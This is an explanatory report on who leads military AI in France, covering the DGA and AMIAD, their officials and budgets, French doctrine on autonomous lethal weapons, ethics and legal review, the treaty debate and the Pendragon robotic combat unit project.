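# Who leads military AI in France: the DGA procurement agency and the AMIAD agency

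## The two agencies and the people who run them

Two agencies in the French armed forces ministry direct most of the country's work on military AI. The older one, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), is the procurement agency, which specifies, tests and buys weapons for the armed forces. The other is AMIAD, the ministerial agency for defence AI, which the government created on 1 May 2024 so that the ministry could build AI with its own engineers. Patrick Pailloux has run the DGA as delegate general for armament since 17 November 2025. Bertrand Rondepierre has run AMIAD since it was created. Both agencies report to the armed forces minister, and neither has authority over the other.

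The DGA, founded in 1961, employs about 10,000 people, while AMIAD had 202 staff in March 2026. The DGA manages the big programmes, including nuclear submarines, frigates, the Rafale fighter and the next aircraft carrier. It specialises in long programmes with large contractors, but Pailloux thinks this is no longer enough. In a trade-fair interview, Daily Euronaval's *3 questions à Patrick Pailloux* (2026), he listed AI among the technologies that oblige the DGA to shorten its development cycles. He also pointed to centres where DGA experts and people from the forces develop, test and buy equipment together.

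The Defence Innovation Agency has been part of the DGA since 2018. It funds research and looks for useful inventions outside the usual arms industry. Until 2024, it was the closest thing the ministry had to an AI office.

### From the Villani report to AMIAD

The policy goes back to 2018, when the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani wrote a report for the government that named defence as one of the main fields of application for AI. Rondepierre, a graduate of the École polytechnique who was then an engineer at the DGA, contributed to the defence part. He told the parliamentary defence committee on 29 January 2025 that companies he had sounded out in those years, after his training in AI, had said AI was not a key subject (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025).

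In September 2019, a ministry task force issued its own report, which became the first French strategy for AI in defence. The ministry set up a small cell to coordinate AI projects within the Defence Innovation Agency, where Michaël Krajecki, a computer scientist from the University of Reims, led the AI work. The policy thus developed inside the DGA, which Joël Barre headed from 2017 to 2022, as one of several innovation themes.

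This produced many projects but not much equipment. Rondepierre told the deputies that about 400 use cases already existed when he took office in 2024, and that the pressing need was to get them into production. In *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) judge that the ministry's efforts remained scattered among its services, directorates and staffs for several years.

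The ministry signed a new AI strategy on 18 January 2024 and hired Rondepierre on 1 February. The minister, Sébastien Lecornu, made this public on 8 March in a speech to students of the École polytechnique. Lecornu (2024), in *Ordre du jour de Monsieur Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées*, compared AMIAD to the atomic energy commission, which de Gaulle founded in 1945 and which began the French nuclear deterrent. AMIAD's purpose, on this account, is sovereignty, meaning that France should be able to build, inspect and run AI without depending on a foreign state or company. The ministry later designated defence AI an essential security interest of the nation at the opening of a new AMIAD building in Bruz, near Rennes, according to *Intelligence artificielle l'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, published on the website of AASSDN, an association of former members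 of the military secret services. The wording resembles that of the EU treaty article that lets a state exempt arms purchases from common market rules.

### Artemis.IA and the case for in-house engineers

An older programme, Artemis.IA, helps to explain why Lecornu wanted to employ engineers and not just set up another buying office. It was meant to let the ministry store its data and process them in bulk, and to supply the computing power. Rondepierre conceived it in 2015, and two large French contractors, Thales and Atos, got the work. At the 2025 hearing, the deputy Édouard Bénard complained that the programme, announced in 2022, had still produced no concrete results. Rondepierre admitted fault. He said that the technology of 2015 was probably not mature enough and that "we were probably right a little too early", but added that some things had still come of the programme.

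A decade from idea to disputed result is normal for a submarine but far too long for AI software, because the methods of 2015 are obsolete well before delivery.

Rondepierre blamed the timing, not the contractors. Artemis.IA fits the argument he made for AMIAD that morning, though he did not give it as the reason for the agency. He told the Assemblée nationale that the ministry had tended to outsource for decades, and that this no longer works in digital matters because the ministry needs people who can make AI products themselves to be competent. He added that the ministry cannot freely share classified data with suppliers, and that some uses, above all nuclear deterrence, must stay in the hands of the state. AMIAD therefore builds some products alone, orders others from companies and develops others jointly with them. Rondepierre says he has no reason to put his own team on a product if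 industry can supply it on time and at the right quality and price.

But in-house engineers have not solved the problem Artemis.IA was supposed to solve. Rondepierre said in 2025 that the ministry still handled secret data by rules inspired by paper documents locked in safes, and that his main task for the year was to find a technical way past these separate data stores. More than a year later, AMIAD told Le Gleut and colleagues that it still collected data largely by hand. Staff often carry it on physical media and sometimes have to travel to a unit or company to fetch it.

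### Three classes of use

AMIAD sorts military AI by use. The first class is administrative AI, which French officials call "organic" AI. It covers chat assistants, document processing and inventory forecasts, which the ministry uses as any other employer would. AMIAD delivered a chatbot for the whole ministry in 2024.

The next category is decision support, which Rondepierre calls AI "en temps réfléchi", roughly AI for situations in which people have time to think. Sensors, intelligence services and open sources now produce more information than analysts can read. The software ranks this information, highlights what seems important and may propose several courses of action to an officer, who chooses. This category also includes logistics in the field.

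The last class is embedded AI, which runs inside a missile, a drone, a vehicle or an aircraft's electronics, usually in real time. Engineers have to fit it into the computing power, energy and cooling available on board. The army showed an early example, an anti-drone cannon with an aiming aid, during an exercise on the Larzac plateau. In a related project, Proteus, AMIAD and the army's technical section are adding software that follows several drones at once and helps the gunners direct their fire. Pendragon, the experimental robotic combat unit, also belongs in this class. Most of the hard questions about how far a weapon may act on its own concern embedded AI.

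The classes differ in who has to agree before a system can be used. AMIAD can write a chatbot and put it on the ministry's network itself. Rondepierre explained that putting an algorithm into a submarine or an aircraft requires three parties to talk: the young AI firm that wrote it, the big contractor that knows the whole vessel or airframe, and the state. The DGA usually represents the state.

### The officials

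Emmanuel Chiva was delegate general when Lecornu placed AMIAD outside the DGA. He had founded simulation and software companies before becoming the first director of the Defence Innovation Agency, which was responsible for AI policy before AMIAD. He ran that agency from 2018 until he took over the DGA in July 2022.

Pailloux, who replaced him in November 2025, has a background in computer security and intelligence. He headed ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, from 2009 to 2014, and then the technical directorate of the DGSE, the foreign intelligence service. When he arrived, the DGA already had a deputy for digital and cyber affairs, at the same rank as the deputies for deterrence and for space. The ministère des Armées' *Instruction N° 79 ARM DGA MI du 09 juillet 2025* (2025) lists all three among its addressees.

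Rondepierre left state service and was working for Google DeepMind before he came back to lead AMIAD. He told the deputies that other engineers were also returning from large technology companies for the same kind of mission, and that the number of applications had astonished him. His work now includes some diplomacy. France wants to open a NATO centre of excellence for defence AI in Rennes, and La Lettre's *Otan : Paris obtient les soutiens de Londres et Berlin* (2026) reported on 22 October that Rondepierre and General Cyril Carcy had won British and German support for it. NATO was due to decide by Christmas, and the centre would open in 2027. The United States would like there to be fewer such centres.

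Alain Droniou, the technical deputy director, is responsible for engineering under Rondepierre. Thierry (2026) interviewed him for the magazine Numerama at the end of October, in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*. The technical deputy director oversees the AI specialists, data engineers, developers and security experts, and prepares the technical opinions that the director issues to the rest of the ministry.

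### Who decides and who pays

AMIAD is a "service à compétence nationale", a ministry service with a national remit but no legal personality. Rondepierre set out how it works in the ministère des Armées' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024). The minister chairs an executive committee that defines AI strategy, and AMIAD's director reports to it. The committee's permanent members are the chief of the defence staff, the delegate general for armament (who heads the DGA), the secretary general for administration and the director general for digital affairs. So the delegate general sits on the committee that Rondepierre reports to, but has no authority over him.

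The director signs defence contracts, manages the agency's own budget line and acts as the ministry's technical authority on AI. AMIAD makes and supplies tools for the armed forces but does not operate them. A forces deputy, who by default is also the agency's second in command, meets the services every quarter to settle priorities. The Defence Innovation Agency still helps pay for AI research and doctoral theses, but in a reversal of the 2019 arrangement, AMIAD now steers that research and has a cell representing AI within the older agency.

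AMIAD depends heavily on the DGA for its daily operations. Its main site is on the grounds of a DGA centre in Bruz, and its research team works at the École polytechnique in Palaiseau. The DGA is formally the large employer of AMIAD's staff, the Bruz centre does part of the recruitment, and the DGA handles some purchases on the agency's behalf. Some of these details may be out of date, because an instruction of 8 January 2026 set out AMIAD's organisation again, and Le Gleut and colleagues mention it without describing any change.

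The DGA's influence is most visible in funding. At the January 2025 hearing, the committee's chairman spoke of more than 2 billion euros for defence AI by 2030. A deputy, Emmanuelle Hoffman, said 2 billion between 2024 and 2030, and Rondepierre referred to "the 1.8 billion euros announced by the minister". Nobody at the hearing explained the difference. Probably all three meant the same allocation in the military programming law, the multi-year defence budget for 2024 to 2030, and the politicians rounded it up. If so, the chairman's "more than" overstated the amount. The same law sets aside 20 billion euros for digital technology as a whole.

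Neither figure is AMIAD's budget. Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that "we" had chosen not to transfer all these funds to AMIAD, and that many programmes therefore remained with the DGA. He was answering Frank Giletti, a deputy, who had asked what part of the 700 million euros of new commitments for an unmanned combat aircraft in the 2025 budget would go to AI. Rondepierre gave no figure, because the programme was not his. He instead described work with the air force on reinforcement learning, in which software learns to fly and fight by trial and error in a simulator. He hoped to test such software first in the air force's training simulators and later in flight, but gave no date. He also admitted that he sometimes met reluctance.

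The 2024 instruction provides for AMIAD to coordinate the ministry's defence AI projects, but Rondepierre said explicitly that he does not steer all the programmes. This makes it hard to accept the claim in AASSDN's *Innovation AMIAD une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* that the agency also supervises every project. AMIAD leads on AI for administration and much of decision support. For AI inside major weapons, it advises and supplies parts, and the DGA decides what to buy. The supply of those parts also depends on the DGA's contracts. La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026) reported in November that Pailloux is revising these contracts so that weapon systems can take in AI from start-ups and from AMIAD.

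### Staff

Rondepierre does not complain about money. He says his main resource is the people he hires, and AMIAD is behind its hiring plan. Lecornu promised 300 engineers and doctoral students. On 1 January 2025 the agency had 105 people, about fifty of them experts from existing ministry teams, and Rondepierre was counting on 300 experts in 2026. By March 2026 the total was 202, including 29 researchers, and Le Gleut and colleagues expected more than 300 "by 2027". AMIAD had added 97 people in a little under fifteen months. At that rate it would reach 300 around the middle of 2027, although "by 2027" could mean a delay of only a few weeks.

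The target has also become easier to meet, because Lecornu's 300 were all technical people, while the 202 include staff of every kind. The agency has its own cells for law, finance, personnel and communication. Rondepierre planned for three quarters of the hires to be technical, which would mean about 225 engineers and researchers in a staff of 300.

Rondepierre wants a tenth of the staff to be soldiers, about thirty by the end of 2026. The soldiers, who are not computer specialists, come from operational posts for two or three years and return with some knowledge of AI. He regards this as training for future commanders. He expects many of the civilians to leave too, for large AI companies. The state cannot match private salaries, but he says that with new pay scales, money is no longer an obstacle to recruitment.

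### The digital defence commissariat

AMIAD's position within the ministry may change. On 1 September 2025 the ministry merged its directorate for digital policy, its network operator and the Defence Digital Agency, previously part of the DGA, into a single digital defence commissariat under the minister. General Erwan Rolland heads it under the ministère des Armées' *Décret du 27 août 2025* (2025). The ministère des Armées' press statement *Réforme du numérique au ministère* (2025) said that AMIAD would join the commissariat in 2026.

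Rondepierre had been less definite in January 2025. He accepted that AMIAD would eventually join the commissariat, but only after the agency's build-up, and said that from the end of 2026 one might begin to think about a possible convergence. He saw an advantage in joining: the commissariat could take over hosting, cloud services and the running of computers such as the classified supercomputer Asgard, leaving AMIAD free to work on AI. He also expected to remain attached to the minister.

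It is unclear whether the move has taken place. In July 2026, Le Gleut and colleagues still described AMIAD as a separate agency, and in October La Lettre called Rondepierre its head, a title he could keep inside the commissariat. The terms of the merger matter more than its date because they determine whether Rondepierre keeps reporting directly to the minister. If he does, little changes except who manages the servers. If he has to go through General Rolland, AMIAD loses its main advantage in dealing with the far larger DGA.

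## What the officials mean by controlled and trustworthy AI

Rondepierre and Pailloux build and buy weapons under a rule that others developed between 2019 and 2021, when Florence Parly was armed forces minister. Parly summarised it in a speech in April 2019: "Terminator will not march on 14 July." The defence ethics committee, an advisory body she set up in January 2020, explained the full rule in a 2021 opinion, which separates two classes of weapon.

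### Forbidden and permitted weapons

France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA in French), which identify, select and engage targets without human supervision or a chain of command. Le Gleut and colleagues define them as also able to change their behaviour or goals beyond their original programming. France considers such weapons incompatible with international humanitarian law because nobody could guarantee that they would tell fighters from civilians, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and take precautions before an attack.

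France permits lethal weapons with autonomous functions (SALIA). Such a weapon may find and strike a target by itself, but a human chain of command sets the mission's goals, the rules of engagement, and where, for how long and under what conditions the weapon may act. Many weapons in service already have some autonomy. The senators cite the fire-and-forget missile, which pursues its target after launch without further help from the person who fired it.

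A person "in the loop" authorises each use of force, while a person "on the loop" sets limits beforehand, supervises the weapon and can interrupt it, but need not approve every shot. Le Gleut and colleagues describe the permitted class of weapons as having a person on the loop. France's general standard is "appropriate human control", which it prefers to "meaningful human control", the term common in international talks, because it finds its own wording easier to apply. The French wording is also more flexible, since control that is appropriate for a frigate under missile attack may be far too little for a patrol in a town.

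Read literally, the ban is narrow. The ministère des Armées' *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019) rules out systems that wholly escape human control in defining and carrying out their mission, and says that fully autonomous lethal weapons did not yet exist. Few armies would want a weapon that sets its own mission, so France gave up little. Almost any weapon the DGA might buy would be permitted, so what matters is how tightly commanders and engineers limit it.

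### Trust in proportion to risk

The task force wanted AI to be "de confiance, maîtrisée et responsable" (trusted, controlled and responsible). It meant that systems should be robust and secure, and should help soldiers without being a "black box", while people remain responsible for the action. For such trust, engineers must design a system rigorously enough that it stays within the limits people have set, and the ministry must be able to evaluate and certify it. For critical uses such as weapons, the ministry must also be able to audit and modify the algorithms and training data. This is partly why the officials connect control with sovereignty. Foreign suppliers have to meet a comparable standard.

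The level of trust depends on what the software does. The task force's examples range from a film recommender to software on which flight safety depends. Engineers start with a risk analysis at the design stage to identify the most critical functions and set the requirements for development, testing and monitoring in service. For a critical function, the analysis may lead them to rule out a technique or require a person to validate the output at certain steps. They can also pair a neural network, the kind of learning software behind most modern AI, with a second algorithm that keeps its behaviour within bounds.

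The task force admitted that existing standards for critical software did not suit neural networks. It also thought a performance test was not enough unless the ministry also set requirements for how developers work.

### What the ethics committee added in 2025

The minister later asked the defence ethics committee for an opinion on AI as a whole. The committee answered in January 2025 with *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, which sets out nine principles and twelve recommendations. The minister appoints the committee's eighteen members. Its chair is Bernard Pêcheur, formerly a senior member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The DGA's adviser on finance, law and ethics also has a seat.

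Several of the principles restate existing law. France uses force only where international law allows it, and military AI is subject to the same law as any other military equipment. The EU's AI Act, which regulates civilian AI, exempts military systems. The committee also wanted research to remain free of advance bans, because France has to understand devices that an enemy might use, even if its own forces are not allowed to use them.

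The more original parts concern what happens after delivery. The committee thinks the right amount of automation depends on the situation, so commanders should be able to raise or lower it for a given function. Soldiers should learn to notice when an AI function has become degraded, polluted or inadequate, and to take over. They should also keep the skills to fight without it. An officer may doubt the machine's proposal and decide otherwise. Officers who make decisions at a lower level must report them up the chain of command. Responsibility can never fall on the AI, and the ministry should define the duties of everyone involved, including manufacturers, programmers and the people who label training data.

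Some passages are hard to reconcile with this. The committee's list of possible uses includes help with targeting "or even targeting", and help with combat decisions or even making those decisions. The committee also wants decision aids robust enough to offer reliable "reflex solutions" when a commander is mentally overloaded. A commander in that state can hardly exercise the doubt that the committee calls legitimate.

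### The drone that loses its radio link

About two weeks later, Rondepierre told deputies at his Assemblée nationale hearing that AMIAD does not write the ministry's ethics of AI. It works with the ethics committee, follows a doctrine that others set, and develops tools with the forces that will use them. He said nobody in the ministry would accept a tool that command could not control. He added that if the deputies asked about a particular system, he could show them evidence of how AMIAD had applied the ethical rules.

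His most useful example was a drone or a remotely operated munition sent into the field. If the radio link works, command can approve the shot, which puts a person in the loop. But in Ukraine, he said, jamming is almost constant, and the operator may have no link at the moment of the strike. Command then has to give the machine clear conditions for firing, and decide how it should behave, before it is launched.

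Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack armoured vehicles in a valley during the next thirty minutes. The commander has decided to use lethal force against anything that fits a description, without having seen a particular vehicle. Software on the drone classifies whether an object on camera fits that description. If it misclassifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle, the commander cannot see the mistake or call the drone back.

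This is a difficult case for the French rule. A person on the loop is supposed to be able to interrupt the weapon, but jamming removes that ability, so for that part of the flight the commander is neither in the loop nor fully on it. Yet the drone does not seem to belong to the forbidden class, because it is carrying out an order from a human chain of command. While it is jammed, only the limits set beforehand on target, place and time keep it under human control.

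Rondepierre treated the problem as one of responsibility. He said that commanders need to bear clear responsibility and that AMIAD must give them the means to exercise it. If it does not, he said, he will have failed in his mission. He did not specify what those means would be for a drone that nobody can communicate with.

### Legal review and the speed of decisions

Under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use. Rondepierre thinks AI changes the kind of evidence this review requires, but does not call the review itself into question.

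He did not elaborate, but the reason is fairly clear. Engineers can measure the blast of a shell and the spread of its fragments. For software that recognises vehicles, reviewers also need to know which images it was trained on, how often it errs, and whether it was tested in conditions like those where the army will use it. The ethics committee wanted an end-to-end review when AI contributes to identification, classification or opening fire. French procedure already requires a new review when an innovation changes a weapon's functions enough to cast doubt on the earlier legal opinion, so software that changes every few months could need many reviews.

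Cuer (2026), in *Du drone à l'essaim*, treats a drone swarm as both a means and a method of combat. On that view, lawyers have to consider how the drones fight together, as well as the individual drone, before they can clear a swarm.

The deputy Catherine Hervieu raised the speed of decisions, citing Israel, where operators reportedly looked only briefly at targets suggested by AI before ordering strikes. Rondepierre declined to comment on Israel. He agreed that one purpose of AI is to shorten the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and that people could no longer keep up if the cycle shrank towards zero. But he did not think this was inevitable, because people choose the speed when they design and use the tools. AMIAD works with the forces so that they can always make decisions "that make sense".

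This answer works well for planning a strike, where an army usually has time to wait. It is weaker for defence, because the attacker sets much of the pace. If a French engineer builds a pause into an anti-drone gun, the drones keep approaching during that pause. The ethics committee expects that mass attacks will make it necessary to automate some tasks, and Le Gleut and colleagues want France to be able to counter threats that move faster than people can react.

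### Who checks the systems

AMIAD's risk cell, SANGRIA, whose name stands for the security, analysis and management of risks linked to AI, evaluates algorithms intended for defence systems. According to Le Gleut and colleagues, AMIAD treats the AI as one component of a larger system, so the evaluation covers the whole capability and the means of supervising it, securing it or taking back control. An algorithm that passes the evaluation in a gun whose operator confirms each target could therefore fail it in a drone that nobody can recall.

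AMIAD also audits tools from outside. Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that these audits cover security and "alignment", a term AI researchers use for whether a system does what its makers or users intend. He said the purpose is to know precisely what is inside the tools. That is ambitious, because an audit can look for hidden problems but a clean result does not prove there are none. Le Gleut and colleagues warn that an enemy could corrupt training data to alter an algorithm's later behaviour, and that some models may contain back doors if nobody controls the whole supply chain.

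The DGA has a separate safety procedure, set out in a circular signed in December 2024 under Chiva (DGA, 2025). Experts in its technical service give opinions on the safety of the equipment and software it buys for the forces. They work independently of the project teams and may recommend limits on use or impose prohibitions. A project team that decides not to consult them has to record that decision and takes responsibility for safety itself.

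The procedure has several gaps from the point of view of AI:

- It deals with dangers to the crew, the operators and friendly troops nearby. A civilian whom the software mistakes for a target is a matter for the legal review.
- Unmodified products bought off the shelf are normally exempt if the forces use them as the manufacturer intended.
- If another service runs the purchase, the DGA's experts step in only at that service's request. This would appear to include contracts that AMIAD signs for itself.
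- Commanders may depart from the safety opinion when military circumstances justify it. They do so on their own responsibility, and the DGA must be told.

All of this is understandable for a procurement agency, which has traditionally worried about guns that explode or aircraft that crash. But a drone can be safe for its crew and still attack the wrong people. The important checks against that risk are SANGRIA's evaluation and the legal review.

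### Do engineers know what their systems will do?

Rondepierre's January 2025 claim about control is hard to accept as it stands. Speaking as a technician, he said it is an illusion to think that AMIAD does not control the technologies it works on. He said the engineers who produce a system know its effects "very exactly" and can explain them.

Le Gleut and colleagues, by contrast, write that AI systems, unlike conventional software, can behave in ways that are hard to predict. Their performance may vary when conditions differ from those of training, and they sometimes make mistakes whose causes are not immediately clear. In 2019 Rondepierre's own ministry, the ministère des Armées, had already acknowledged that AI coped poorly with unknown environments and that changing a few pixels could fool image recognition. The software has improved greatly since then, but in war it still faces many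 conditions it was not trained for and an enemy trying to deceive it.

A more defensible version of the claim is that engineers may know how a system performs on average in tests, and can build firm limits around it, such as a geographical boundary beyond which a drone cannot fire. They can know those limits exactly even if they cannot predict each judgment the software makes inside them. AMIAD's practice fits this version better than the one its director gave to the deputies. If engineers knew exactly what the AI would do, there would be less need for SANGRIA to examine how people can take back control.

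A commander who sets the conditions for firing before launch relies on the software to apply them. To bear real responsibility, the commander needs an honest account of when the software fails. An assurance that the engineers know its effects exactly cannot replace that account.

### The argument over a treaty

France's rule binds only France, but in 2013 the country helped put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on the subject there since 2017. Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and several Nordic countries share the French position on fully autonomous lethal weapons.

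The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that go further. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target human beings or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest. The French definitions do not distinguish between a drone that targets tanks and one that targets soldiers. Supporters of a treaty can also point to Numerama's *Robots tueurs autonomes* (2026), which describes autonomy as already present at every stage of an attack, from observation and identification to the selection and striking of targets.

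The ministry's task force replied in 2019 that a preventive ban would not solve the legal and ethical problems. Rondepierre told the deputies that he was personally "not certain" more regulation was needed, though he added that international questions were beyond his remit. AMIAD gives technical advice to the ministries concerned but does not conduct the negotiations. Rondepierre argued that existing law already covers a lot. He also said AI spreads too easily to control at the source, because anyone with a computer can run powerful algorithms, whereas nuclear weapons require complex technology. If new rules came, he expected them to govern how AI is used, as the AI Act does for civilians.

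The point about spread is a sound objection to banning algorithms, but a weak one against a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would govern uses, and Rondepierre himself thinks rules could apply to those.

Le Gleut and colleagues are more openly opposed to new rules. Some of the people they heard compared autonomous weapons with anti-personnel mines, which the Ottawa Convention banned in 1997. The senators find the comparison not fully relevant because no treaty currently bans autonomous weapons. But mines were also legal until states agreed to ban them, so the lack of a treaty has little bearing on whether states should adopt one. The senators' concern about competition is more serious. Russia is giving more autonomy to munitions such as the Lancet while opposing binding rules, and a treaty without Russia might restrain only states that already limit themselves.

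They also argue that when drones fight drones, lethal force against people is no longer directly at issue. This argument is persuasive for an anti-drone gun, provided the target really is unmanned. They recommend that France develop increasingly autonomous systems for defence without adding new norms that would make it fall behind.

States could have settled some of this at the UN conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 (Vie publique, *Systèmes d'armes autonomes*, 2026), but they did not agree on binding rules. *Qui décide de tuer quand une arme devient autonome ?* (Olivier, 2026) reported on 28 November that any agreement would have to wait until 2028, and that for now there was only a new calendar of talks. The Red Cross had wanted rules much sooner. The French agencies therefore have at least another year of development with no new international limit.

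### An international centre in Rennes

While the treaty talks continue, France is trying to get its allies to agree on how to test military AI. On 12 November 2026 the ministry announced the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID), which should open in Rennes in summer 2027. It grew out of the plan for a NATO centre of excellence that Rondepierre had been promoting. NATO has frozen the creation of such centres, and France decided not to wait, though it still hopes for NATO accreditation.

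Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (2026) describes the centre's task as developing common methods for evaluating and deploying AI, and sharing experience from operations. Allies who fight together need to know how far they can rely on one another's software. The centre will not build AI for the forces, which remains AMIAD's job. It is to have at least 34 staff, 17 of them French. It has no announced power to approve or forbid a weapon, so its influence will depend on whether governments adopt its methods.

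Six allied countries had expressed interest by mid-November, but none had made an official commitment. The ministry invited representatives of 22 nations to Rennes on 19 and 20 November to work out how the centre would operate and who would govern it. It left formal commitments to a meeting in March 2027.

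## Pendragon, the robotic combat unit built by AMIAD

Pendragon is an experimental combat unit of ground robots and drones. AMIAD and the army's Future Combat Command run the project jointly and want a first unit in 2027. The machines are meant to cooperate without a person controlling each one, so AMIAD's software has to interpret what each machine sees and work out how the whole group moves and fights.

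The army already had a slower plan, the Vulcain programme, launched in 2021 to bring robots with AI onto the battlefield by 2040. After the war in Ukraine began, General Schill, the head of the army, warned in Conflits' *What was expected for 2030 or 2035 will arrive much sooner* that ground robots would arrive sooner than expected. By July 2026 the army was describing Pendragon as the next step after Ukraine rather than a copy of what was done there, according to Boursorama's *Programme Pendragon* (2026).

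The official figures for the unit's size differ. Le Gleut and colleagues quote the ministry as planning about twenty ground and air platforms, but the ministère des Armées' *Note aux rédactions*, a press notice, gives an eventual total of 75. ANKASAM's *France to establish its first combat robot unit by summer 2027*, which relays an article in the French magazine Le Point, gives a similar total, made up of 10 to 15 ground robots and about 60 drones. The figure of twenty probably refers to the experiments, and 75 to the complete unit.

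Some ground robots would carry ammunition and supplies, and others machine guns or heat-seeking missiles. Some drones would scout for long periods, and others would strike. An officer working on the project's tactics reportedly said that about fifteen soldiers in the rear would direct the machines, replacing 120 to 130 soldiers at risk. These figures come from a summary of *Le Point*'s reporting by the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva, so they need some caution. If they are right, each soldier would be responsible for about five machines.

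### Five lines of work

AMIAD described five lines of work to Le Gleut and colleagues. The most ambitious is collective behaviour, in which software must direct different kinds of machine on real terrain and revise its tactical reasoning in real time. If a drone spots a vehicle behind a farmhouse, for example, the software might send a second drone to confirm, keep one robot under cover and move another to block the road. If the enemy then shoots down the first drone, the software has to replan with the remaining machines. A mixed group is harder to direct than a swarm of identical drones, because a robot weighing two or three tonnes cannot follow a drone across a ditch.

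The second line of work is the autonomy of each machine, which AMIAD evaluates and adapts so that the machine can operate as part of the group. The third is field trials, for which AMIAD relies on the army to provide regiments, the army's technical section and the grounds of the Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan military academy in Brittany. AMIAD also has a robotics laboratory with ENSTA, an engineering school overseen by the DGA.

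The fourth line is tactics, for which the Future Combat Command is writing the doctrine and the trial scenarios. The last is integration with the army's command systems: SICS, which units use to share positions and orders, and ATLAS, which the artillery uses to direct its fire. A link to ATLAS would presumably let Pendragon's drones pass targets to the artillery, and the unit could then cause harm well beyond the range of its own weapons.

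### Navigation without satellites

Most drones find their position from satellite signals such as GPS. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a jammer can easily drown them out. Pendragon is therefore due to test other methods, including navigation by sight.

In a typical system of this kind, a camera films the surroundings, and software finds the machine's position by matching features, such as a crossroads or the edge of a wood, with stored images or a map. Between matches, the software uses the shift in the picture to estimate how far the machine has moved. Small errors add up until the next match corrects them. Darkness, smoke and snow make matching harder, as does shelling that has changed the landscape since the stored images were taken.

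This also affects human control. A robot applies any geographical limit on firing using its own estimate of its position, so if that estimate is off by 200 metres, the boundary it applies is off by the same distance.

### Trials in 2026

The army began a new phase of trials of Hermione, a Polish-French ground robot that runs on hydrogen, at Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan on 14 January 2026. Army Recognition's *French Army tests hydrogen-powered Hermione UGV* lists the subjects of the trials as the robot's autonomy, how long its energy lasts, and how it fits into a unit. Altair's *Francuzi testują roboty* (2026) identifies a second vehicle in the army's photographs, the Barakuda from the French company Shark Robotics. The testers were also looking at hydrogen generators and tethered drones as ways to extend Hermione's reach, according to TechCentral.ie's *French army tests AI powered robotic vehicle*.

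These reports appeared within days of the start, so they describe aims, not results. On 2 July the army showed another robot, the TEC800, at Guer, where the academy is. The ground machines that Le Point described that month had combustion engines, so hydrogen may have been one of several options.

AMIAD can also test in an "aviary", an enclosure where drones can fly safely. For a visit by the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, the ministry announced three demonstrations there: automated identification and firing, the pursuit of a flying drone, and detection by sound. The first is the most sensitive, and the ministry did not specify in its announcement whether a person would approve the shot.

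An enclosure is a sensible place to start testing, but it doesn't reproduce mud or enemy action. AMIAD told Le Gleut and colleagues that it struggles to test non-deterministic algorithms in conditions close enough to present-day combat. Such algorithms may behave differently when the same situation recurs, so one successful run proves little and engineers need many runs in varied conditions. France has few test sites, and companies told the senators that trials with jamming or armed systems, both of which Pendragon needs, are particularly hard to arrange. AMIAD's answers to the senators mention a lot of work in progress on collective behaviour, but the published part doesn't include any measure of how well it performs.

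### Building without a specification

In a conventional programme, the DGA and the armed forces first define in detail what they need, a large contractor develops it, and the DGA tests and accepts the product. Pendragon instead began with an operational ambition and no detailed specification. AMIAD tries out parts from companies and research laboratories and adds those that work. The trials that began in January 2026 were meant to supply data for the unit's requirements.

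AMIAD is also the integrator, which makes all the parts work together, a job normally done by a big contractor. AMIAD brings the suppliers together in a group called the Pendragon Hub, and some of the software uses models from the French company Mistral AI, as Thierry reports. The ministry keeps control of the overall architecture and the most critical functions. This should let it replace one company's robot with another's without asking a contractor to redesign the whole system.

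The Patroller drone programme is an example of what Pendragon's managers want to avoid. The army chose the drone in 2016, and Safran was to deliver fourteen systems from 2018 under a contract worth about 330 million euros. One crashed during an acceptance flight in 2019, and the first did not reach its regiment until February 2024. By then Ukraine was using cheap drones in huge numbers. Vautrin announced in April 2026 that the ministry was abandoning the programme.

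The DGA can also work from a short specification, so Patroller does not represent all its programmes. In 2022 its Defence Innovation Agency asked companies for a short-range attack drone with four performance requirements: destroy a light armoured vehicle, fly for thirty minutes, hit within about a metre of its target and reach five kilometres. It also wanted a price below 20,000 euros and a demonstration within a year. The forces have been receiving the resulting weapon, Damocles, since late 2025. The larger difference from Pendragon is that KNDS and Delair supply Damocles as a finished weapon, whereas AMIAD has to assemble Pendragon itself.

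Because AMIAD builds Pendragon itself, the state knows more about the system but also bears more of the blame if it fails. AMIAD would also be checking its own work, since SANGRIA, which evaluates the algorithms, is part of the agency. A contractor's algorithm would at least be reviewed by someone outside the company that wrote it.

### What a commander could still control

AMIAD told the senators that the tactical options its AI eventually proposes will be new to current doctrine. This could be an advantage, because an enemy cannot find such tactics in a French manual and a robot can draw fire in ways no officer would ask of a soldier.

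But commanders also use doctrine to predict what their subordinates will do. A captain who orders a platoon to take a ridge knows roughly how the lieutenant will do it, and can see when something has gone wrong. If a robot turns away from the ridge, the captain may not know whether this is a clever manoeuvre or a fault.

Limits set in advance still partly work when the software uses unfamiliar tactics. Engineers can keep the software within a boundary or a time limit whatever plan it chooses. But people write limits with familiar tactics in mind, so a plan could obey every limit and still be one the commander might never have agreed to. For example, if the permitted area includes a village, the software might send armed robots through it because that is the fastest route.

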